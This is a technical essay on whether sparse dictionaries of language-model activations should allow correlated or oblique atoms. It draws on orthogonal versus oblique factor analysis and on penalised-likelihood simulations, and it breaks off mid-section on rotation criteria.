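# Should sparse dictionaries of model activations allow correlated atoms? Lessons from orthogonal and oblique factor analysis

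## Factor models, sparse dictionaries and two meanings of "correlated"

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured variables by a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. It originated in mental testing, and psychologists, biologists and market researchers still use it. Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods from signal processing and machine learning that represent each data vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and its entries are called atoms. In the last few years, researchers have applied these methods to the activations of language models, mostly through the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns such a dictionary. They hope to split the activations into parts that a person can understand.

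Factor models and sparse dictionaries both break an observed vector into directions and amounts, and researchers using either must decide whether the parts have to be orthogonal or may be correlated. But the two fields use these words for different properties, neither of which implies the other. Factor analysts call factors orthogonal when their amounts are uncorrelated across people, while SAE researchers call atoms orthogonal when their directions are at right angles.

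### The factor model

Suppose a few hundred students sit six tests: vocabulary, reading and grammar, then arithmetic, algebra and geometry. Students who do well on one verbal test tend to do well on the other two, and likewise for the mathematical tests. A factor analyst might put this down to two abilities that nobody can observe directly, and write

$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ holds one student's six scores, each measured from the average over all students, and $f$ holds that student's two abilities. $\Lambda$ is a 6 × 2 table of loadings: the entry $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight with which ability $j$ enters test $i$. The remainder $\varepsilon$ covers whatever is peculiar to a single test, such as a knack for reading diagrams, or plain luck on the day. The model takes each ability to have variance 1, and takes the remainders to be independent of the abilities and of one another.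 The covariance matrix of the scores is then

$$\Sigma = \Lambda \Phi \Lambda^{T} + \Psi.$$

$\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of unique variances, which are the variances of the tests' remainders. $\Phi$ is the factor correlation matrix. It is the identity matrix in an orthogonal factor model, so the abilities are uncorrelated, but its off-diagonal entries are free in an oblique model.

Hirose and Yamamoto (2013), in *Estimation of oblique structure via penalized likelihood factor analysis*, use a six-variable example whose numbers suit these tests. Each variable loads 0.9 on its own factor and 0 on the other, each unique variance is 0.19, and the two factors correlate at 0.6. Every test then has variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. Two verbal tests correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while vocabulary and algebra correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49. Neither vocabulary nor algebra loads on the other's factor,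 so their correlation comes entirely from the correlation between the abilities and would be zero with $\Phi = I$ and the same loadings.

The analyst sees only the scores and has to infer the factors and loadings from them. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems* that any two solutions with the same $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^T$ and the same $\Psi$ give the data the same distribution, and that there are infinitely many such solutions. One can always set $\Phi = I$ and absorb the dependence between the factors into the loadings. For the six tests, one way to do this keeps the verbal tests' loadings at 0.9 and 0 and gives each mathematical test a loading of 0.54 on the first factor and 0.72 on the second. The first factor is still verbal ability, but the second is now the portion of mathematical ability that verbal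 ability does not predict. Two mathematical tests still correlate at 0.54² + 0.72² = 0.81, and vocabulary and algebra still correlate at 0.9 × 0.54 ≈ 0.49, so the two versions could not be distinguished with any amount of data on these six tests.

In the version with correlated abilities, no test loads on both factors, so the two columns of the loading matrix are orthogonal. In the version with uncorrelated factors, the three mathematical tests load on both factors, and the cosine of the angle between the columns is about 0.51. So a factor model can have uncorrelated factors and non-orthogonal loading columns, and it is still called an "orthogonal factor model" because "orthogonal" refers only to $\Phi$.

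The data don't determine which solution to choose, so analysts usually prefer a sparse one. If most loadings are zero, an analyst can interpret a factor from the few tests that load on it. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1947 discussion of simple structure. In the extreme case, perfect simple structure, each test loads on at most one factor. Only the correlated version of the six tests has this property.

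The two main ways to get a sparse solution are rotation and regularisation. A rotation method first estimates the loadings, assuming for convenience that $\Phi = I$, then transforms them to minimise some measure of non-sparseness. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate. A regularised method includes a sparsity penalty in the estimation itself. Hirose and Yamamoto warn that using such a penalty with $\Phi$ fixed at the identity can give the wrong loadings if the true factors correlate.

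### Features as directions, and superposition

For each input, such as one word of a text, a layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, with one number per neuron. Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time usually doesn't work. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

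Interpretability researchers therefore look at directions in the space of activations instead of single neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that, approximately,

$$x \approx \sum_j \rho_j\, w_j,$$

where each $\rho_j$ is the strength with which some property is present in the input and $w_j$ is a fixed direction for that property. A feature is a property that the network represents in this way; it is the true quantity that an analyst hopes to recover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. Only a few of all possible features are present in any one input, and the dictionary methods depend on this.

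A space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a network that represents more features than it has dimensions must use some directions that are not orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and demonstrated it in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31 and the others about −0.81.

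Overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up some of its neighbours. This does little harm when features are sparse, because two neighbours are seldom active together, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) can remove much of the interference. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than two-dimensional ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that only $m$ directions can be exactly orthogonal in $m$ dimensions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $m$.

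Almost is as far as it goes, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give the classical lower bound on overlap. It implies that for $N$ unit-length directions in $m$ dimensions, with $N > m$, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}}.$$

For 4,608 directions in 1,152 dimensions, this floor is about 0.026, which corresponds to an angle within two degrees of a right angle. Because a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions cannot be fully orthogonal, an argument for orthogonal atoms in such a dictionary can only be an argument for nearly orthogonal ones.

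### The sparse autoencoder

Ordinary factor analysis returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite this limit as the reason to use larger dictionaries when activations are in superposition. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used an SAE to decompose the activations of a 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 directions.

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, much wider than its input. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

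$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The function $\sigma$ makes the coefficients $z_i$ non-negative and mostly zero. The columns $d_i$ of $D$, scaled to unit length, are the atoms. A latent is one hidden unit, with its encoder direction, atom and coefficient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, among others, avoid calling it a feature because it may not match a feature of the network. A column of $\Lambda$ corresponds roughly to an atom, and a factor to a coefficient, though sparsity applies to different parts of the two models.

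A latent's encoder direction can differ from its atom. If features were orthogonal, the best direction for detecting a feature would also be the direction that represents it, but when features overlap, a good detector has to point away from neighbouring features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of only 0.57 between encoder directions and atoms in a trained SAE, with worse agreement for latents that had a close neighbour in the dictionary.

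Training minimises a loss that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write in the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises codes that are not sparse, and the third, which only some designs use, revives latents that have stopped firing. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so designers keep it low in other ways.

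The early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It encourages sparsity, but it also shrinks the coefficients of latents that should be active, which harms reconstruction. Doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient would also halve the penalty without making the coefficients any sparser or changing the reconstruction. Holding the atoms to unit length prevents this.

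TopK SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest coefficients on each input and set the rest to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly. The drawback is that a punctuation mark gets as many latents as a dense technical phrase. BatchTopK, proposed by Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the $B \times k$ largest coefficients across a batch of $B$ inputs. Inputs still average $k$ active latents, but in their experiments some activated one and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection, so the code for one input no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

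This loss has no term for the angle between two atoms. The unit-length constraint fixes only the diagonal of the Gram matrix $D^T D$, the table of inner products between atoms. Researchers who want orthogonality have to add it. For instance, the SAE in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses TopK with an extra term that sums the squared inner products over all pairs of atoms. The standard loss also has no counterpart of $\Phi = I$, since it makes no assumption about how coefficients vary together across inputs. TopK couples the latents a little, because one latent can enter the code only by pushing another out, but this does not force the codes to be uncorrelated.

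### Correlated codes and oblique atoms

Two features or latents have correlated codes if their coefficients co-vary across inputs. Two atoms are oblique if their inner product is not zero. Correlations between codes depend on the data and change with the text, while obliqueness can be computed from the dictionary $D$ alone. The same distinction applies to the network's own features and their directions. Correlated and uncorrelated codes both occur with oblique atoms and with orthogonal ones.

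| | Directions nearly orthogonal | Directions oblique |
|---|---|---|
| **Codes uncorrelated** | Two unrelated concepts, such as "plural noun" and "chess" | Two independent features that share one dimension and point opposite ways |
| **Codes correlated** | "January" and "February" in a wide layer | "December" and "Christmas" in a narrow layer |

The pair of unrelated concepts is invented, but it follows a pattern found in real models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, semantically unrelated concepts tend to have almost orthogonal vectors in the unembedding space, which the model uses to score candidate next words.

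Shi and colleagues give an example of two features that share one dimension. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference $f_1 - f_2$. The features' directions have a cosine of −1, which is as far from orthogonal as possible, but their codes are uncorrelated. A ReLU readout still recovers both features unless both are present and cancel, which happens once in 10,000 inputs at $p$ = 0.01.

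Both correlated pairs come from a single set of experiments. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each of about 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia text, and trained autoencoders to reconstruct those records from a smaller layer. Each feature is the presence of a word, so the features are known exactly. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and in fairly narrow layers the directions for the months form a circle that follows the calendar. "Christmas" lies close to "December", so when both words are present the overlap *helps* to reconstruct "Christmas". In wider layers the months' directions move towards right angles, even though the text is the same and the words co-occur exactly as often. How often two features co-occur therefore does not by itself determine the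 angle between their directions.

In a trained SAE too, latents can fire together without their atoms pointing in similar directions. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies networks that model gene activity in single cells. In one of its dictionaries, with 4,608 atoms in 1,152 dimensions, the latents fire together in clear modules, but the mean pairwise cosine between atoms is only 0.0007. This mean is weak evidence by itself. Positive and negative cosines presumably cancel, since the mean is well under the floor of 0.026 for the root-mean-square cosine, and random directions in that many dimensions would also average close to zero. The comparison between modules is more informative. Atoms from the same module were hardly closer to each other than atoms from different modules, with a difference of less than a tenth of a standard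 deviation.

The two properties are still related in practice. In Prieto and colleagues' narrow layers, the directions are oblique *because* the words co-occur. The angle can also depend on which atoms one chooses to describe the same vectors. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares the directions for a general concept and a more specific one, such as mammal and dog, and finds a cosine of about 0.72, averaged over many pairs. Yet the difference between them, dog minus mammal, is almost exactly orthogonal to mammal. A dictionary with atoms for "mammal" and "dog" is therefore oblique, while one with atoms for "mammal" and "what sets dogs apart from other mammals" is nearly orthogonal, much as the six tests allowed two sets of loadings. Representing a dog takes one active latent in the oblique dictionary and two in the orthogonal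 one, so a sparsity constraint is not neutral between them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the same pattern in word vectors built from co-occurrence statistics alone, so the right angle does not show that the network has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

The practical question is what angles a dictionary should allow between atoms whose features co-occur. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, favor keeping the atoms nearly orthogonal, because an unconstrained SAE tends to merge features that should stay separate. Prieto and colleagues' results support allowing oblique angles, because if co-occurring features lie at such angles inside the network, a dictionary that forbids them cannot match the features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy data, the features are exactly orthogonal but fire together. An SAE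 recovers them when its L0 is right and mixes them when its L0 is too low, which suggests that the sparsity level, and perhaps the width of the dictionary, matters more than any rule about angles.

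## Why a sparse model with uncorrelated factors finds the wrong loadings

A model that fixes $\Phi = I$ excludes the clean description of the six tests, because the two abilities in that description correlate across students. A sparsity penalty can then select only the sparsest description with uncorrelated factors. Hirose and Yamamoto show that the loadings it selects can be far from the true ones, however large the sample.

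### The penalised likelihood

The method chooses the loadings and unique variances that maximise

$$\ell_\rho(\Lambda, \Psi) = \ell(\Lambda, \Psi) - N\rho \sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(|\lambda_{ij}|).$$

Here $N$ is the number of students, $p$ the number of tests and $m$ the number of factors. The function $P$ is a penalty on each loading, and $\rho$ sets its strength. The log-likelihood $\ell$ measures how well the model fits the scores. If the factors and remainders have normal distributions, it is

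$$\ell(\Lambda, \Psi) = -\frac{N}{2}\left[p\log(2\pi) + \log|\Sigma| + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S)\right], \qquad \Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^T + \Psi,$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the observed scores. The scores enter only through $S$, so the penalty alone decides between sets of loadings that imply the same $\Sigma$.

The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute loadings (their L1 norm), so $P(|\lambda|) = |\lambda|$. At each step of the fitting algorithm, it moves a loading towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at exactly zero if the loading would otherwise change sign. This produces real zeros, but it also shrinks the large loadings. The minimax concave penalty, MC+, avoids most of that shrinkage. Its slope matches the lasso's at zero, then falls steadily until the penalty is flat, so all sufficiently large loadings receive the same penalty. A parameter $\gamma$ controls how soon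 the penalty flattens. MC+ approaches the lasso as $\gamma$ grows and becomes a plain cutoff as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The choice of penalty can matter a lot even when the true factors are uncorrelated. *Sparse estimation via non-concave penalized likelihood in factor analysis model* (Hirose and Yamamoto, 2012) gives an example with 50 observations in which the lasso could not find the correct pattern of zeros at any value of $\rho$. On the same data, MC+ found it for every $\rho$ between 0.20 and 0.37.

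They also prove that as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the penalised solution approaches the ordinary maximum likelihood loadings, rotated to minimise the same penalty. The proof requires the solution to change continuously as it approaches that limit. The older rotation methods are thus the special case in which the analyst gives up no fit for sparsity, and this case is enough to explain what goes wrong when the factors are correlated.

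Most work on penalised factor analysis before 2013 assumed uncorrelated factors, and some later work does too. For example, *Approximated penalized maximum likelihood for exploratory factor analysis* (Jin, Moustaki and Yang-Wallentin, 2018) develops an approximation for the orthogonal case to avoid some of its computational drawbacks.

### The six tests, estimated twice

Hirose and Yamamoto simulated 50 observations from the six-test model, in which the factors correlate at 0.6. They applied the lasso with $\rho = 0.01$, first with $\Phi$ fixed at the identity and then with the factor correlation estimated along with everything else. With the test names added, the results were:

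| | Vocabulary | Reading | Grammar | Arithmetic | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True loadings**, factor 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| factor 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Lasso, $\Phi = I$**, factor 1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| factor 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **Lasso, $\Phi$ estimated**, factor 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
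| factor 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

With $\Phi = I$, the loadings for the verbal tests are about right, but the first column has no zeros left. An analyst who saw only these loadings would probably call the first factor general ability and the second a special talent for mathematics. Both runs used the same data, penalty and penalty strength, so the assumption about $\Phi$ caused the whole difference.

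The false loadings are close to what the orthogonal lasso would find with unlimited data, so the small sample of fifty observations is not the main cause.

### Why the first column fills up

Suppose the sample is so large that $S$ equals the true covariance matrix, $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^T + \Psi$. An orthogonal model with loadings $\hat\Lambda$ and the correct unique variances fits it exactly when $\hat\Lambda\hat\Lambda^T = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^T$. The solutions have the form

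$$\hat\Lambda = \Lambda G, \qquad GG^T = \Phi.$$

If the factors correlate, $G$ cannot be the identity, so the true $\Lambda$ does not fit. Infinitely many $G$ still work, because multiplying $G$ on the right by any rotation leaves $GG^T$ unchanged. They all have the same likelihood, so a weak penalty selects the $G$ that minimizes the penalty on $\Lambda G$.

With two factors, $G$ has one row for verbal ability and one for mathematical ability. The condition $GG^T = \Phi$ requires each row to have length 1 and the two rows to have an inner product of 0.6, so they are two arrows in a plane, about 53° apart. The analyst can rotate the arrows together but can't change the angle between them. A verbal test's two loadings are 0.9 times the first arrow's coordinates, and a mathematical test's are 0.9 times the second arrow's.

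A test has a zero loading only if its arrow lies along one of the axes. To match the true loadings, the two arrows would have to lie on different axes, which are 90° apart. The arrows are not 90° apart, so at most one of them can lie on an axis, and the model can recover at most three of the six true zeros.

The L1 penalty favours putting one arrow there. The absolute coordinates of a unit-length arrow add up to 1 on an axis and to as much as 1.41 halfway between two axes. If the verbal arrow lies along the first axis, then

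$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the absolute entries sum to 1 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. The obvious alternative is symmetric, with each arrow equally far from its own axis:

$$G \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its entries sum to about 2.53. The sum keeps rising as the arrows turn from the first position to the second, then falls as they turn further, returning to 2.4 when the mathematical arrow reaches its axis. The symmetric choice is therefore a local maximum of the L1 sum, and no $G$ has a sum below 2.4.

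For the lopsided choice, $\Lambda G$ is the loading matrix of the uncorrelated version of the six tests described earlier, in which each mathematical test loads 0.54 on one factor and 0.72 on the other. From 50 observations, the lasso estimated the 0.54 loadings at 0.53 to 0.59 and the 0.72 loadings at 0.62 to 0.71.

The mirror-image solution, in which the mathematical tests load on only one factor and the verbal tests load on both, has the same L1 sum of 2.4. The choice between the two solutions is therefore arbitrary in this example and depends on random variation in the sample. If one group of tests has larger total loadings, the penalty is lower when that group loads on only one factor.

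The argument also applies to more factors. Suppose the row of $G$ for one factor lies entirely on one axis. Every other row's coordinate on that axis must then equal the correlation between its factor and the first. All the tests that depend on a factor correlated with the first therefore load on the same column, which becomes dense. Hirose and Yamamoto report that, in their experience, some row often lies on an axis, but they do not prove that this always happens.

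This is consistent with a theorem that Jennrich proved in *Rotation to Simple Loadings Using Component Loss Functions* (2004). The theorem guarantees that orthogonal rotation with any of a family of penalties, including the L1 norm, recovers perfect simple structure "whenever it exists". If the factors are correlated, no orthogonal rotation gives perfect simple structure, so the guarantee does not apply.

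### Varimax comes closer

Varimax, the classic orthogonal rotation from 1958, selects a different $G$. As *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) describes it, varimax maximises the sum of the variances of the squared loadings, which makes the large loadings larger and the small ones smaller. Taking the variance within each factor's column, the criterion is

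$$V(\Lambda) = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_{ij}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

For the six tests, the varimax criterion $V$ can be calculated by hand. The lopsided loadings have squares of 0.81 and 0.29 in the first column and of 0 and 0.52 in the second, which gives $V \approx 0.13$. The symmetric loadings are about 0.85 and 0.28, with squares of 0.73 and 0.08 in both columns, which gives $V \approx 0.21$. No rotation gives a higher $V$, so varimax selects the symmetric loadings, which the L1 penalty avoids.

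| Solution | Verbal tests (factors 1, 2) | Mathematical tests (factors 1, 2) | Sum of absolute loadings | Squared error, all loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, correlated factors | 0.90, 0 | 0, 0.90 | 5.40 | 0 |
| Lasso, uncorrelated factors | 0.90, 0 | 0.54, 0.72 | 6.48 | 0.97 |
| Varimax, uncorrelated factors | 0.85, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.85 | 6.83 | 0.50 |

The varimax loadings contain no zeros, but they are closer to the true loadings. Each test loads three times as heavily on its own factor as on the other, so an analyst would still sort the tests into the right groups. Varimax uses squared loadings, and a loading of 0.28 has a square of only 0.08, so spreading the error over six small loadings worsens the criterion only slightly. The L1 norm is lower for a solution with three exact zeros, even when that solution also has three large false loadings.

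On other data the two criteria can be nearly interchangeable. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) compares varimax with "absmin", an orthogonal rotation that minimises the L1 norm directly. In a limited set of experiments, absmin's solutions explained only marginally more variance. But explained variance would not have revealed the problem here, since all the choices of $G$ reproduce the six tests' covariance matrix equally well.

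### The simulations

Hirose and Yamamoto then compared the methods on three larger sets of simulated data. Model A is the six-test example with the mathematical loadings lowered to 0.8. Model C has 100 variables and four factors, each with 25 variables of its own. Its loadings range from 0.9 on the first factor to 0.6 on the fourth. Model B is smaller. Every pair of factors correlates at 0.6. For each model, they generated 1,000 data sets at each sample size of 50, 100 and 200.

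They chose the penalty strength with three standard criteria, AIC, BIC and CAIC, which reward fit and charge for each nonzero loading, with CAIC charging the most. The results for Model A with BIC, alongside those for two rotations that need no penalty strength, were:

| Method | Factors | Error, N = 50 | Error, N = 100 | Error, N = 200 | Share of true zeros found, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
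| MC+ | correlated | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Lasso | correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Promax rotation | correlated | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| MC+ | uncorrelated | 1.21 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Lasso | uncorrelated | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Varimax rotation | uncorrelated | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Hirose and Yamamoto define the error as a mean over the loadings, but their printed values look like sums. With unlimited data, the squared error for Model A, summed over all 12 loadings, is 0.77 for the lopsided solution and about 0.45 for the symmetric one. The printed errors at N = 200 are similar, at 0.77 to 0.84 for the orthogonal lasso, depending on the criterion, and 0.46 for varimax. The printed values can be used to compare methods on the same model, but they aren't the error of a typical loading and can't be compared between models of different sizes.

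As the sample grows from 50 to 200, the error of MC+ falls from 0.14 to 0.01 when the model allows correlated factors, but only from 1.21 to 0.89 when it requires uncorrelated ones. The orthogonal model's error cannot fall much further, because the lopsided solution is wrong even with unlimited data. An orthogonal model that fits can recover at most half of the true zeros, and MC+ recovers 42%. Both models detect nearly all the loadings that really are nonzero, so the orthogonal model's mistake is to add loadings where the true value is zero.

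MC+ does worse than the lasso under the orthogonal model, although it is the better penalty under the oblique model. The mirror-image solution probably explains this. For Model A, the solution that keeps the mathematical tests clean has an error of 0.97, while the other has an error of 0.77. The lasso penalty is slightly lower for the solution with the smaller error, but the MC+ penalty is flat for large loadings, so it is nearly the same for both. If MC+ produced each solution half the time, its average error would be 0.87.

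The factors in Hirose and Yamamoto's 2012 simulations were uncorrelated, so these simulations serve as a control. One of the simulated models was much like Model A, with six variables, two factors and loadings between 0.70 and 0.95. With MC+ and BIC at N = 200, the orthogonal model had an error of 0.012 and found 96% of the true zeros. The orthogonal model with a sparsity penalty thus performs about as well as the oblique one when the factors are uncorrelated, which rules out a general weakness in the penalty or the algorithm.

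Varimax also wrongly assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, but its error on Model A is about half that of orthogonal MC+. So the assumption causes some error by itself, and adding a sparsity penalty causes more. When the model allows correlated factors, the penalty reduces the error instead, and oblique MC+ has a lower error than promax, an oblique rotation. Model B shows the same pattern at N = 200, with errors of 0.07 for oblique MC+, 2.11 for orthogonal MC+ and 1.02 for varimax.

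The results for Model C are less clear-cut. At N = 200, oblique MC+ still has a much lower error than orthogonal MC+ (0.67 against 19.2) and finds practically all the true zeros, against 65%. When BIC sets the penalty strength, varimax (13.0) beats orthogonal MC+, but the orthogonal lasso (12.1) does slightly better than varimax. When CAIC sets the strength, the error of orthogonal MC+ drops to 9.12 and it finds 86% of the true zeros.

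That is more zeros than an exact fit would normally allow. A rotation in four dimensions has six free angles, which is generally enough to put six zeros into $G$, half of the 12 that the true pattern needs. The stronger penalty presumably pushed the false loadings to zero and made the fit somewhat worse. So the claim that sparsity and orthogonality together do the most damage holds for the two smaller models and for weak penalties, but a strong enough penalty can partly undo that damage.

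Model C also shows why Hirose and Yamamoto wanted a penalised method rather than an oblique rotation alone. Rotation starts from the maximum likelihood loadings, which are available only when there are more observations than variables. With 100 observations of the 100 variables, neither varimax nor promax could run, but oblique MC+ found 99% of the true zeros.

### Twenty-four psychological tests

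Hirose and Yamamoto also analyzed real data from a classic set of 24 psychological tests. According to R Documentation's *Harman Example 7.4*, Holzinger and Swineford gave the tests to 145 seventh- and eighth-grade children in a Chicago suburb. Hirose and Yamamoto fitted four factors with MC+, once with uncorrelated factors and once with correlated factors, and again chose the penalty strength with BIC.

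With uncorrelated factors, all 24 tests load on the first factor, with loadings between 0.17 and 0.75. Nine of those loadings are zero when the factors are correlated, and the total number of zero loadings rises from 26 to 43 out of 96.

The verbal tests, fifth to ninth in the list, follow much the same pattern as the mathematical tests in the six-test example. In the orthogonal solution, they load 0.47 to 0.56 on the first factor and 0.41 to 0.71 on the second. In the oblique solution, four of the five load zero on the first factor and 0.72 to 0.81 on the second. If the argument about $G$ applies here, the orthogonal loadings of those four tests imply a correlation between the two factors of just under 0.6, about the same as in the simulations.

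This evidence is weaker than the simulations because nobody knows the true loadings of these tests. Some psychologists deliberately look for a general factor that affects every test, with narrower factors beside it, and they might find the orthogonal solution sensible. We can't choose between the solutions by fit either, because Hirose and Yamamoto report a goodness-of-fit index only for the oblique model. It is 0.87, which they consider possibly good enough, although their rule of thumb is more than 0.9. The example does show that the dense first column occurs in real data and that freeing $\Phi$ removes it.

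### Conditions for the failure

The error depends on how strongly the factors correlate, and 0.6 is a strong correlation. In the six-test example, a false lasso loading is 0.9 times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 it would be 0.27, compared with 0.14 under varimax, and at 0.1 it would be 0.09, compared with 0.05. Many analysts ignore loadings below about 0.3, so they would hardly notice the problem when factors are weakly correlated. Only data can show how often real factors correlate strongly. Hirose and Terada (2022), in *Sparse and Simple Structure Estimation via Prenet Penalization*, call the orthogonal model "often oversimplified" and consider the oblique model more realistic in many cases.

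The derivation also assumes perfect simple structure, which the six tests and Models A and C all have. If many tests depend on several abilities, the sparsest description may not be the true one, even when $\Phi$ is free. Hirose and Terada warn that the lasso can then set small but real loadings to zero, and that these mistakes can distort the other loadings.

In the simulations, the fitted model always had the right number of factors. An analyst who didn't know the number might add a third uncorrelated factor to the six tests to capture what the two abilities share. Each test would then load 0.70 on this general factor and 0.57 on a factor for its own group. This solution fits the covariance matrix perfectly, but its absolute loadings sum to about 7.6, compared with 6.48 for the lopsided solution, so allowing an extra factor would not by itself stop the lasso from producing the false loadings.

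The different choices of $G$ fit equally well only because the model assumes normal distributions, for which the covariance matrix contains all the information in the data about the loadings. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) studies factors with leptokurtic distributions, which have a sharp peak and heavy tails. It proves that, under its identifying assumptions, varimax recovers the original factors from the principal components, because the fourth powers in the varimax criterion use information that is not in the covariances.

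## How oblique methods recover correlated factors, and when they can

To analyse the six tests correctly, an analyst has to let the two abilities correlate and estimate how strongly they do. Oblique rotation does this successfully for the six tests, as does penalised estimation if it leaves the factor correlation free. On other data, success depends mostly on how many of the true loadings are zero and where those zeros are.

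### Turning each axis separately

In the first step of an oblique rotation, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the analyst fits the model with $\Phi = I$, usually by maximum likelihood, and obtains an initial table of loadings $A$. This table only has to reproduce the covariances, and nobody needs to be able to interpret it. In the second step, the analyst chooses an invertible matrix $T$ whose columns all have length 1, and computes

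$$\Lambda = A\,(T')^{-1}, \qquad \Phi = T'T.$$

The columns of $T$ have unit length, so the diagonal entries of $\Phi$ are 1 and every factor keeps a variance of 1. The fit doesn't change, because $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda' = AA'$ for every such $T$. The analyst can therefore choose the $T$ that minimises $Q(\Lambda)$, a measure of how far the loadings are from sparse. Orthogonal rotation is the special case in which $T'T = I$.

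Suppose the first step gave the lopsided loadings for the six tests, with 0.9 and 0 for each verbal test and 0.54 and 0.72 for each mathematical one. The transformation that repairs them is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (T')^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A mathematical test's new loading on the first factor is 0.54 − 0.75 × 0.72 = 0, and its new loading on the second is 1.25 × 0.72 = 0.9. The verbal tests' loadings don't change, and the off-diagonal entry of $T'T$ is 0.6, the true correlation between the factors. The columns of $T$ are the axes. The two groups of tests lie in directions 53° apart, and an oblique rotation can turn each axis separately to align one with each group.

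### What the rotation minimises

The older oblique criteria differ in what they count as simple. Promax starts from the varimax loadings and raises each one to a power, commonly the fourth, keeping its sign. For the six tests, this turns a small loading that was a third of the large one into about a hundredth of it. Promax then looks for the oblique transformation that brings the loadings closest to this exaggerated target in squared distance. Quartimin needs no target. It minimises

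$$\sum_i \sum_{j<k} \lambda_{ij}^2\,\lambda_{ik}^2,$$

which is zero when no test loads on two factors. Oblimin is a family of criteria that adds a parameter for how strongly the factors may correlate, and quartimin is one member of it. Geomin takes the geometric mean of each test's squared loadings, with a small constant added to each, and sums over the tests. One loading near zero is enough to make a test's term small, so geomin tolerates tests that load on several factors but not on all of them.

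Component loss functions are simpler. They apply one function to each loading separately and add up the results. The function has to increase with the size of the loading and be concave, so that the step from 0 to 0.1 costs at least as much as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues study the family

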